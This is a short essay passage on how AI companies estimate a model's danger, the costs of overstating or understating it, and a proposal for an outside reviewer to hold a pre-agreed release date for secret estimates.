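The estimate may also be wrong. One that overstates a model's danger can lead to unnecessary safeguards and delay useful products, which costs the company and its customers money. If the company publishes it, critics can point out the exaggeration, and the company has a strong incentive to listen. An estimate that understates the danger puts everyone else at risk, and outsiders cannot correct it if it is secret. Frisch and Peierls's low estimate of the critical mass did no lasting harm because it reached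 people who could correct it.

An outside reviewer with access to the full estimate could catch some of these errors without making it public. The reviewer should also have a say in how long the estimate stays secret, because the company has a stake in that decision. If the two agree on a release date before anyone knows the result, the company cannot choose to delay only bad news. To postpone that date, it should have to persuade the reviewer, for instance by showing that it has not yet been able to fix a weakness.
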